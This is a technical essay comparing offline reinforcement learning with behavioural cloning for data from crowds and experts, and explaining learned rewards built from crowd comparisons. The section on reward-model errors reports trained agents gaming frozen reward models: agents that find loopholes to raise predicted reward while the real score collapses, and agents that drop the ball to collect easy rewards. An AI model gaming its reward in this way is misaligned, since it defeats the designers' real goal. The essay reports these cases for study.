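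A sparse reward is therefore less of an obstacle here than for a cart that begins with random steering, as long as some recordings reach the reward. If nobody ever got through the doorway, every target is 0 and there is no reward to propagate to earlier states. The two newcomers' recordings can also be joined only if they pass through the same state, or through states that the network treats as alike.

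### Why untried commands look good

The maximum in the target is risky because it includes commands that nobody gave. Suppose ten untried commands are each truly worth 0.3, and the network's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.61, so a bad command can easily look better than a recorded one worth 0.6. The inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier steps. A cart that was still training would try the command, hit the frame and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm never gets that correction.

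Three widely used methods prevent this in different ways. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds pessimism directly to the value function. It minimises

α · [ average of Q(s, a) over commands a drawn from μ − average of Q(s, a) over recorded commands ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

where μ is a distribution that favours commands with high estimated values and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first average pushes those values down. The second pushes recorded commands back up, so the penalty falls mainly on commands outside the data. With a suitable α, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the method tends to overdo this and underestimate.

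CQL's pessimism depends on how rare a command is. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the value estimates have no other error, the gap between CQL's value and the true one follows

Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_β(a|s))² / π_β(a|s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy that produced the data. For a policy that always gives one particular command, the sum is 1 if half the recordings contain that command and 99 if only one in a hundred does. Two excellent drivers in a crowd of two hundred would be in the second position. Their steering may be the best in the dataset, but the penalty on relying on it is about a hundred times larger.

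Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an unrecorded command. It learns a second function, V(s), for how good a state is, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. It fits V to the recorded commands' values with a lopsided squared error, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes as

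|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded commands. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best one. Suppose 80% of the commands in some state are worth 0.2 and 20% are worth 0.9. V is then 0.34 at τ = 0.5, 0.46 at 0.7 and 0.87 at 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a finite sample.

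IQL trains the policy by weighted cloning, weighting each recorded command in proportion to exp(k(Q − V)), where k sets how strongly value affects the weight. With k = 3, the commands worth 0.9 count about eight times as much as the others, so the policy chooses them 67% of the time instead of 20%. If only 1% of the recordings contained the better command, the policy would choose it about 8% of the time. So IQL, too, seldom chooses good commands that are rare in the recordings, even though it needs no explicit penalty.

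TD3+BC takes an ordinary value-learning algorithm, TD3, and ties its policy to the data with a cloning term. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or not?*, write its objective as choosing π to maximise

average over recorded pairs (s, a) of [ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

A small λ keeps the policy close to a clone, while a large one lets it depart from the recorded command where the gain in Q is large enough. In tests of twelve settings of this balance on simulated robots, giving Q more weight improved results with low-quality data, but lowered them or left them unchanged with high-quality data. The cart would therefore need a smaller λ for the trained drivers' recordings than for the newcomers'.

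*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) found the same pattern with agents that adapt to new tasks. Value learning without an offline safeguard did best on low-quality data but much worse than the offline methods on near-optimal data. Anyone pooling recordings from both groups has to choose one setting for both, usually without knowing how good the mixture is.

Staying close to the data can also make the reward almost irrelevant. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero or the dataset's average. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies were very competitive with policies trained on the true rewards. If all the data come from an expert, a method that stays near the data will act like the expert whatever the reward is. A good result on expert recordings is therefore poor evidence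 that the reward is right, and a reward that ignores touches on the door frame may cause no visible trouble until someone adds the newcomers' data.

### Coverage and the worth of an expert

How far can a method get from imperfect recordings? Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, answer with a coverage coefficient, C*. It is the smallest number for which

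d*(s, a) ≤ C* · μ(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here d* is how often the optimal policy takes a given action in a given state, and μ is how often that pair appears in the data (a different μ from CQL's). C* is 1 when the data come from the optimal policy. If the optimal policy spends 2% of its steps straightening up from an angle, and 0.5% of the recorded steps show that, C* is at least 4. If no recorded steps show it, C* is infinite.

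Expert data can have poor coverage by this measure. People don't act perfectly at every step, and even a perfect driver's recordings may start from different places than the cart will. If two trained drivers always started straight on, C* would be infinite for a cart that sometimes starts at an angle.

Kumar and colleagues then bound how far each kind of learner's expected return can fall short of the best possible. They assume that no episode's return exceeds 1, as with a reward of 1 for success. Without logarithms and constants, the bounds are

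cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

pessimistic offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

where |S| is the number of states, H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded steps. Take 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million steps, which is about 28 hours of driving at ten commands a second.

| C* | Cloning | Pessimistic offline learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
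| 2 | 50.01 | 0.16 |

With perfect data, cloning has the better guarantee, and no method can improve on it in the worst case without further assumptions. The two bounds on the shortfall are equal at a C* of about 1.002, and by 1.01 cloning's bound is nearly five times as large. These bounds describe the worst case, so a clone with a bound of 0.51 may do far better. A bound of 50 is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The analysis also treats each state separately, whereas a neural network generalises between similar states.

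How the bounds change with more data may be more useful than the figures themselves. The first term of the cloning bound doesn't contain N, so more recording can't remove the loss from copying imperfect people. For a fixed task, the offline bound depends only on C* divided by N. The newcomers' 100 hours would therefore give the same guarantee as the trained drivers' 20 if the newcomers' C* were five times as large, and a better one if it were less than five times as large. This is a reason to buy crowd data, provided the algorithm can use the reward and the crowd's data, despite its errors, covers what a good policy needs.

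The algorithm in this proof subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair, and the penalty is smaller for pairs that appear more often in the data. CQL is a related but different practical algorithm, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly.

### Success-only reward and critical states

A success-only reward limits the return to at most 1, however long the episode is. If the cart could earn up to 1 at every step, the possible loss would grow with the horizon, adding another factor of H to cloning's loss bound. Even with the return limited to 1, offline learning has the advantage on long tasks. At C* = 1.01, raising the horizon from 100 to 400 increases the loss bound from 0.51 to 2.04 for cloning and from 0.11 to 0.24 for offline learning.

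Success-only reward can also show that many choices don't matter. On the open floor, the cart can swing left, swing right or slow down and still get through, but only a few commands work at the doorway. Kumar and colleagues call a state critical if it lacks a large set of nearly optimal actions, and a narrow doorway is one of their examples. An offline learner can use the reward to find good-enough commands on the open floor quickly, while a clone ignores the reward and uses its data to reproduce the exact mix of routes people took.

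Offline learning can provably do at least as well as cloning when a policy spends about one step per horizon in critical states. The proof assumes that states appear in the data as often as they do under the optimal policy, and that the data contains every action in every state a minimum number of times. Expert drivers won't provide that coverage because they rarely give a bad command on purpose. Newcomers driving on the open floor come closer to providing it. Offline learning loses its advantage over cloning on a cliff edge, where every step is critical.

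Whether a state is critical depends on the reward. If the reward counts only success, scraping the frame scores the same as passing it with 1 or 4 centimetres to spare, and driving where people walk would score the same as driving through open space. Offline learning may then settle on any of the "good enough" commands, including ones that a careful driver would have avoided and a cloned policy would rarely have copied.

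### Scripts with noise and people with skill

Noisy data can cover more of what a policy needs than clean data, because they include recoveries from mistakes. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough coverage of the optimal policy's common states, the learned policy's shortfall can grow with the square root of the horizon rather than linearly. They compared CQL trained on attempts by noisy scripts with clones of clean expert scripts, using datasets of equal size. A simulated arm had to complete multi-stage tasks from camera images.

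| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| open-grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

On pick-place-open-grasp, switching to CQL while keeping the expert data added 9 points, and then switching to the noisy data added another 62. Much of the gap between 14.5% and 85.7% therefore comes from what the noisy data contained, which only a method that learns from reward can fully use.

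More randomness can also hurt performance, however. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking and running robots, and CQL got worse as the random share rose. Unlike a noisy script, which stays near the right path most of the time, a random policy may never get near it.

The results on human experts are less clear. Kumar and colleagues used people's demonstrations of four tasks for a simulated robotic hand:

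| Task | Cloning | CQL before tuning | CQL after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Relocate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before tuning, CQL scored lower than behavioral cloning on the first three tasks. After tuning, it scored higher on Hammer, lower on Door and about the same on Pen, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points. Cloning had an unfair advantage because its reported results came from its best checkpoint from all of training.

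They tuned CQL without new attempts by watching its value estimates during training. They took extremely negative estimates as a sign of overfitting, which they countered by randomly switching off 40% of the units in the value network's layers. Where the estimates stayed stable, they used a different regulariser to increase the network's effective capacity. In one simulated maze, tuning raised CQL from 20.8% to 55.9%, just above cloning's 53.2%. When the recordings covered more varied starting positions, tuned CQL reached 67.0% and cloning 55.2%, which is consistent with the argument about coverage.

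Like CQL, IQL is sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed IQL's implementation one choice at a time, and five of the changes each cut its total return by 14% to 17%. These included setting the expectile, τ, too high and leaving out reward normalisation. In a simulator, a researcher can see the drop and undo the change, but at the warehouse each comparison would mean testing another possibly bad policy at the door frame.

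### Why the methods failed on robomimic

Robomimic, which also gave the cloning results for operators of different skill, provides the strongest evidence against using these methods on human data. With a reward of 1 for completing the task, Mandlekar and colleagues trained CQL and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones. They also tried IRIS, which combines value learning with memory of recent steps. The machine-generated data come from many saved versions of a reinforcement learning policy, ranging from poor to good.

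| Data | Plain cloning | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| Can, one experienced operator | 95.3% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 38.0% | 100.0% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% | 22.0% | 92.7% |
| Square, one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% | 78.7% |
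| Square, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 52.7% |

BCQ did better than both kinds of cloning on machine-generated data but worse than both on human demonstrations of Can and Square. CQL nearly always failed on Square. At least the cloning figures seem reliable, because a November 2026 re-run on parts of the human data came within 6 percentage points of the published BC-RNN results on Square and within 7 on Can (*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, 2026).

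One possible explanation is that novices err differently from noisy scripts. A script's noise scatters its commands around a sensible one, so the data include what happens on either side of it. A novice may miss the grasp, hesitate and try again in the same way from one demonstration to the next. This difference probably matters, since adding the "worse" operators' demonstrations to the "better" ones cut BCQ's success rate on Square from 32.0% to 15.3%. It can't be the full explanation, because CQL's success rate was only 5.3% with the experienced operator's data.

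The main human sets also contain only successes. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), which uses the six-operator data to test fine-tuning, describes each set as 300 successful demonstrations. If every demonstration earns 1, the reward can distinguish good steps from bad ones only by how long success takes. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 15 steps instead of 17 raises the discounted return by 0.02, a difference that a value network's errors can easily hide.

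Data from Mandlekar and colleagues allow a partial test of this explanation. A method that learns from reward should distinguish the successes from the deliberate failures in their paired Can data. BCQ succeeded in 44.7% of trials and CQL in 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning and 70.0% for BC-RNN. IRIS did best at 75.3%, but its lead over BC-RNN is about the size of the variation between runs. Even with failures in the data, BCQ and CQL did worse than cloning, though one deliberate kind of failure is much less varied than the many accidental failures of a noisy script.

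Lack of memory is another possible explanation. People's actions depend on what they did a moment ago, so the same recorded state can lead to different commands and outcomes. A value function given only the current state treats those differences as chance. But plain cloning has no memory either, and it beat BCQ by almost 39 points on the six operators' Square data. IRIS, which has memory, only matched plain cloning there. Lack of memory may hurt value learning more than cloning, but these results suggest that adding memory isn't enough.

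Poor tuning is the most likely explanation for CQL's worst scores. CQL got 1.3% on the machine-generated Can data, where BCQ got 75.3%, so human demonstrations can't be the cause there. Kumar and colleagues didn't run their tuned CQL on robomimic, so the two studies don't show how much of the gap tuning would close. In their own experiments, tuning added 9 to 16 points on the three human tasks where any method succeeded. A similar gain on Square would still leave CQL far behind cloning.

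For skilled demonstrations of a precise task, cloning with memory is the safer first choice on this evidence. The case for offline reinforcement learning is stronger when the recordings include varied failures and recoveries, and when someone can tune it without running bad policies in the real world. Kumar and colleagues suggest one way to collect such recordings, which is to clone the expert, run the clone and record what happens. On a physical machine, the failures collected this way include real collisions. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) follows the same design in simulation. It trains a diffusion policy on 200 human demonstrations of each task, then lets the policy make 500 attempts and uses the mixture of successes and failures for further training.

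### Improving on the average of a crowd

A more modest aim is to do better than the crowd's average. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, propose Rerouted Behavior Improvement (RBI) for this. It pools everyone's recordings, clones them to get the average behaviour β(a|s), and estimates each action's value from the returns that followed it. It then looks for a better policy π under the limit

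c_min · β(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max · β(a|s)

RBI limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one because value estimates for rare actions are unreliable. Suppose the data contain 10,000 visits to a state, and returns there have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the estimated value is 0.007 for an action that people took half the time and 0.16 for one they took once in a thousand visits. A method that limits only the total change in probability could shift 25 percentage points onto the rare action, whereas RBI with c_max = 1.5 could raise its probability only from 0.1% to 0.15%.

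Finding the new policy takes a few lines of arithmetic. Say that in some state 60% of the newcomers keep going, 30% slow down and 10% turn sharply, and that slowing down has the highest estimated value and turning sharply the lowest. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5:

1. Give each action half its old probability: 30%, 15% and 5%. This leaves 50% to share out.
2. Raise the best action, slowing down, to its ceiling of 45%. This uses 30%.
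3. Give the remaining 20% to the next best, so keeping going gets 50%. Turning sharply stays at 5%.

The new policy is at least as good as β from every state if the values are exact, and the ratio limits the harm from any errors in them. RBI resembles SPIBB, which keeps to the old policy where data are scarce, but RBI allows a small change everywhere instead of using a threshold count.

Sarafian and colleagues tested it on crowdsourced recordings of people playing four Atari games, with about 1,000 episodes per game. The table shows final scores. "Total variation" limits the total change in probability. DQfD is a value-learning method that constrains the policy less strictly to the demonstrations.

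| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Q*bert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human players | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Clone of the pooled play | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| RBI | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Total variation | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

RBI outperformed the clone in all four games, whereas total variation always did worse than the clone. RBI's largest relative gains were on Q*bert (42%) and Montezuma's Revenge (35%), which has sparse rewards. These gains are encouraging because the data come from a real crowd. However, RBI scored about half the human average on Ms. Pac-Man. Its guarantee is relative to the average behaviour, which the clone copied poorly.

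The lower limit creates a safety problem. With c_min = 0.5, a command that the crowd gave 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 5%, even if the data leave no doubt that it drives the cart into the frame. Setting c_min to zero would remove such known mistakes, but Sarafian and colleagues advise against it because a wrong estimate could then eliminate a good action.

RBI also improves on the recorded behaviour only once. Kumar and colleagues show that several rounds of improvement can work much better when success requires stitching together parts of many poor attempts. In their tests on seven Atari games, a one-round method did significantly worse than CQL on the same noisy-expert data. A single cautious improvement on the crowd's average behaviour is easier to trust, but it loses some of the benefit of stitching.

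### Judging a command by where it leads

Outcome-Driven Action Flexibility (ODAF) loosens the tie to the crowd in another way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, argue that an unrecorded command can be acceptable if it leads to a familiar state. They restrict the search to policies for which, from every recorded state,

the possible next states under π ⊆ the states that the data cover

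Suppose every newcomer turned gently at some spot, but a sharp turn there would bring the cart to a position that others had recorded. A method that constrains actions would discourage the sharp turn, while ODAF would allow it. To apply the rule, ODAF predicts the next state with a learned model of how the world responds, then uses disagreement among several value networks as a sign that the predicted state is unfamiliar.

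Jiang and colleagues tested ODAF on a maze dataset that earlier researchers had designed for stitching. Half the recordings follow a long detour to the goal, and the other half run only from the start to a useful junction. The best path goes through the junction to the goal, but no recording shows the whole path. ODAF and a method designed for stitching both found such paths and beat CQL by a large margin. On six harder mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot must plan over many steps, ODAF averaged 71.9, compared with 63.0 for IQL and 36.3 for CQL.

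The "non-expert" data in the paper come from programs, not people. In one test, the researchers mixed expert data with 50% to 90% random data, which is a poor imitation of data from a crowd of newcomers. In the paper, "safe" means that the next state is familiar. If many newcomers scraped the left side of the frame, contact with the frame would be a familiar state, and the rule would permit commands that lead to it. The learned model adds another risk because a small error in the predicted position could hide a collision.

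### Assessing the data before choosing a method

All this makes the choice of method depend on data quality, which the warehouse may not know. Training several policies and comparing them would answer the question, but it is slow and, on a real cart, dangerous. Asadulaev and colleagues propose a score that needs only the recordings and their rewards, the Bellman–Wasserstein distance. It measures how far the recorded behaviour is from random behaviour:

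1. Train a value function for the people or programs that produced the data.
2. In each recorded state, draw random actions to compare with the recorded one.
3. Give each pair a cost: the estimated value of the random action minus the squared distance between the two actions.
4. Use two small networks to calculate the distance between the recorded and random behaviour from these costs.

Step 4 takes about ten minutes on an older graphics card. A higher score is meant to indicate better data. The score was tested on simulated robots by comparing it with the average result of seven learning methods, including cloning, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the score rose from 0.006 for random data to 469 for medium data and 1,186 for expert data, while the average result rose from 15 to 45 and then 80.

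One exception in their results matters for crowd data. On the hopping robot, the score was higher for data from a single half-trained policy (306) than for a replay of everything recorded while that policy was learning (238), but the learning methods did better with the replay (76 against 62). The replay contains clumsier behaviour but more variety, much like the newcomers' recordings. Distance from random behaviour apparently doesn't fully reflect the value of coverage.

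People also can't use the score directly to choose between cloning and offline reinforcement learning, because the researchers checked it against an average over both. A high score suggests that most methods will do well, and a low score suggests that the data are hard to use. Human driving errors can also be consistent. If the same camera causes two hundred people to steer 6 centimetres to one side, their data could score as well as data from people who drive down the middle.

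In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) tested how much data behavioural cloning needs. They took states from simulated datasets of different quality and, for all but the expert datasets, replaced the recorded actions with those of a strong policy trained on the same data with offline reinforcement learning. A random 1% to 5% of the relabelled data was enough for a cloned policy to reach 90% of the performance it reached with the full dataset. With expert datasets, performance levelled off more slowly as data was added.

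They attribute this to imperfect policies visiting many states that a good policy never will, so extra recordings reduce the clone's average error mostly in states that don't matter. Choosing states that were uncommon, had high-value actions and came early in an episode worked better than choosing at random. For the warehouse, another ten hours of newcomers crossing the same open floor would probably add little, even with perfect commands attached, while ten minutes of unusual approaches to the doorway could add a lot.

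## Turning crowd judgements into rewards

With a success-only reward, nearly every step in the cart's recordings scores 0. People can supply a more detailed reward by judging the recordings. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that annotators only have to judge outcomes, whereas demonstrators have to understand how to do the task.

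Some behaviours are impossible for a person to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) both give the example of robots with many joints and bodies very unlike a person's. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear what reward an engineer should write.

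### From comparisons to a reward for every step

Annotators usually compare two short clips instead of scoring one. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier to give in some tasks and just as useful for learning. To turn the answers into rewards, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It predicts how often people will choose clip A over clip B:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

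where R_A and R_B are the reward model's outputs added up over the steps of each clip. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the prediction is that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

sum over comparisons of −[ y_A · log P(A over B) + y_B · log P(B over A) ]

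where y_A is 1 and y_B is 0 if the annotator chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31, so surprising answers change the model more.

Some surprising answers are accidental. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, and replace the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the model gives A a probability of 99.9% and somebody clicks B, the loss is 3.0 instead of 6.9.

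The offline procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the existing recordings into clips and ask people to compare pairs of them.
2. Train the reward model on their answers.
3. Run the reward model over the whole dataset and store its output as the reward for each step.
4. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, such as IQL, on the result.

Suppose two clips both score 0 under the success-only reward. In one, the cart straightens up in front of the doorway, and in the other it turns towards a wall. An annotator prefers the first. After many comparisons like this, from different positions and at different speeds, the reward model predicts the annotators' choices best if it gives higher rewards to steps where the cart lines up with the doorway. Step 3 then applies that judgement to recordings nobody watched, so even a failed pass contains useful feedback.

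Comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. Ibarz and colleagues note that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. For example, a cart that brushes the door seal and one that hits the frame at full speed both lose to a cart that passes cleanly. Unless someone also compares the brush with the crash, the model may treat them as equally bad.

### When the policy finds the mistakes

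An error in the reward model can do more damage than an error in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour the model scores highest. Suppose the model gives 0.02 per step to a cart that waits in front of the doorway, because raters usually preferred clips of carts in that position. A cart that waits there for 100 steps collects 2, while one that drives through gets 1, so the policy will learn to wait.

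Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari training runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. The problem persisted only with frozen models. Annotators who kept labelling the agent's latest behaviour could mark an exploit as bad once it became common.

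The offline procedure always uses a frozen reward model. Pessimism probably helps, since it keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, which the reward model was trained on. It would help less if the recordings contained many carts waiting in front of the doorway.

Human annotators can also teach the wrong goal. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and compared them with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. The contractors' labels gave similar results in most games and better ones in Beamrider, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized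 deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

The contractors gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. In simulations, that much random error had little effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Uni-RLHF's hundred annotators

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran the offline procedure with a real crowd in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people from a range of professions, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics research. The crowd made 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks and gave more detailed judgements for one other task. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 2,000 comparisons would take one person less than three hours.

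The researchers acted as the experts. For each task they wrote instructions and five example answers with explanations. They mixed in a small set of questions they had answered themselves and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

To test this process, experts labelled 300 clips from a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Crowd workers then labelled clips with the instructions alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Each addition improved accuracy, and the full process reached 98% agreement with the experts.

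That figure shows that untrained people can apply a clear rule. It is weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same rule, because the instructions had already answered most of the hard questions. Annotators were told to compare cars by whether they finished and whether they stayed on the road without a collision, and only then by average speed. Annotators for the Atari games also had to play for at least ten minutes, so they weren't complete beginners.

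The main results compare three sources of reward. The task reward is the one that came with each benchmark or, for driving, one the researchers designed. Scripted labels come from a program that prefers the clip with the higher task reward, and crowd labels come from the annotators. Yuan and colleagues say the scripted labels can be considered expert labels, but no human expert made them. The study compares crowds directly with human experts on only one driving task, which is the source of the 98% figure.

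The table gives average scores for a reward model built on a transformer, a network that takes the preceding steps into account. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 9 datasets | IQL | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| | TD3+BC | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
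| Ant mazes, 6 datasets | IQL | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| | CQL | 50.7 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| | TD3+BC | 19.3 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Robotic hand, 9 datasets | IQL | 59.4 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| | CQL | 2.1 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| | TD3+BC | 14.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

IQL gave the most consistent results. Across all 24 datasets, it averaged about 67 with the task reward, 62 with scripted labels and 60 with crowd labels. The task reward has an advantage because it also determines the score.

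Two of the task-reward baselines look unreliable. CQL failed almost completely on the robotic hand with the task reward, yet scored about 42 with labels a script derived from that same reward. Poor tuning or badly scaled rewards seem a more likely explanation than a real advantage for labels. TD3+BC's three task-reward scores on the walking robot match IQL's to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

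The type of reward model sometimes mattered more than where the labels came from. With a simpler network that processes one step at a time, TD3+BC averaged 74.8 on the walking and running tasks with scripted labels and 51.9 with crowd labels. For the transformer, crowd labels gave an average 8 points higher than scripted labels. Each result comes from only three training runs, and some individual scores varied widely between them.

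Good scores on these datasets also don't prove that the labels were good. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that zero or constant rewards often produce competitive policies on such data. The ant mazes are more interesting because their reward is sparse, while the crowd's labels gave a signal at every step. But with IQL, the crowd's labels worked about as well as the sparse reward, perhaps because the recordings already included enough successes.

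A version of CQL scored higher with crowd labels than with scripted ones in each of five Atari games, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The exception was Breakout, where it scored 33.5 points with crowd labels, 3.0 with scripted labels and 79.9 with the real game score as the reward.

The driving results show success rates for IQL:

| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
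|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The crowd's labels matched a reward that the researchers had built from eight terms and adjusted several times. This is encouraging for tasks where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into numbers. But the crowd beat the task reward on the left turn and did worse on the other two tasks.

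Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained policy as more conservative and better at following rules. They show one left turn in which it waits behind a slow car, while the policy trained on the task reward hits the car. One example can't establish a lower collision rate, and success rates don't separate crashes from other failures. On average, the crowd-trained policy drove 2% slower and accelerated and turned slightly more smoothly.

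### What a minute of human time buys

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips, which is 12 to 20 comparisons a minute. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so even 20 a minute would yield no more than 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues put the actual figure at a few hundred bits an hour.

A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. An Atari player chooses among 18 actions about 15 times a second, which allows up to 3,750 bits a minute. Much of this is redundant, since someone moving left will probably still be moving left a fifteenth of a second later. Demonstrations also cover only the situations the player got into, whereas a comparison can be about a mistake the policy is making now, which a skilled player might never make.

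Ratings and key moments fall in between. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits if people use the scale consistently. A mark on the most important frame in a clip of 200 carries up to 7.6 bits and gives the learner a place to aim for. Yuan and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark key moments, such as turns, in recordings of two mazes. They trained a network to predict the nearest key moment and gave its prediction to the policy as a subgoal. With these subgoals, TD3+BC improved from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one. Results varied a lot between runs, especially in the large maze, but marking key moments looks promising for long tasks with sparse rewards. The researchers didn't report how long the marking took.

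Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made a broader comparison, using simulated robots and driving. They trained reward models on six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar states and actions
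- comparisons between two such groups

Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best on a swimming robot. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise, while reward models trained on ratings and clip comparisons ended up further from the true reward. At the warehouse, an engineer might describe driving fast within 2 centimetres of the frame as bad. That description applies to every recording at once, but the person giving it has to know which features matter.

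A reward model could also differ greatly from the true reward and still work. Models trained on demonstrations matched the true reward poorly but produced near-expert policies for a simulated humanoid. For a four-legged robot, models that closely matched the true reward still produced disappointing policies. Checking a reward model against held-out labels is therefore not enough to predict how the policy will behave.

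These results don't show which type of feedback is best per minute of a person's time. Metz and colleagues simulated all the feedback and supplied 10,000 items of each type, regardless of how long a person would need. At 750 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 13 hours. For the running robot, few people could give demonstrations, because they would have to control every joint by hand. The amount of noise was also a guess, and real people may make more mistakes with one type of feedback than another. Combining all six types didn't reliably help. An average of the six reward models matched the best single type on the running robot but did no better than the typical single type on a walking one.

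Choosing carefully which pairs people compare can reduce the number of labels needed. In one test with only 100 comparisons for a hopping robot, Yuan and colleagues got a score of 42.8 from pairs chosen at random and 63.3 from pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The same kind of reward model had reached 87.1 with 2,000 comparisons. But Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and Christiano and colleagues found that it was worse in some tasks.

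### Expert demonstrations with crowd comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons can also divide the work. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings from an expert game tester to get the agent started, and then comparisons to improve it:

1. Clone the expert's play.
2. Run the clone and ask annotators to compare clips of its behaviour.
3. Train a reward model on the answers.
4. Continue training the agent with the reward model, while collecting new comparisons as its behaviour changes.

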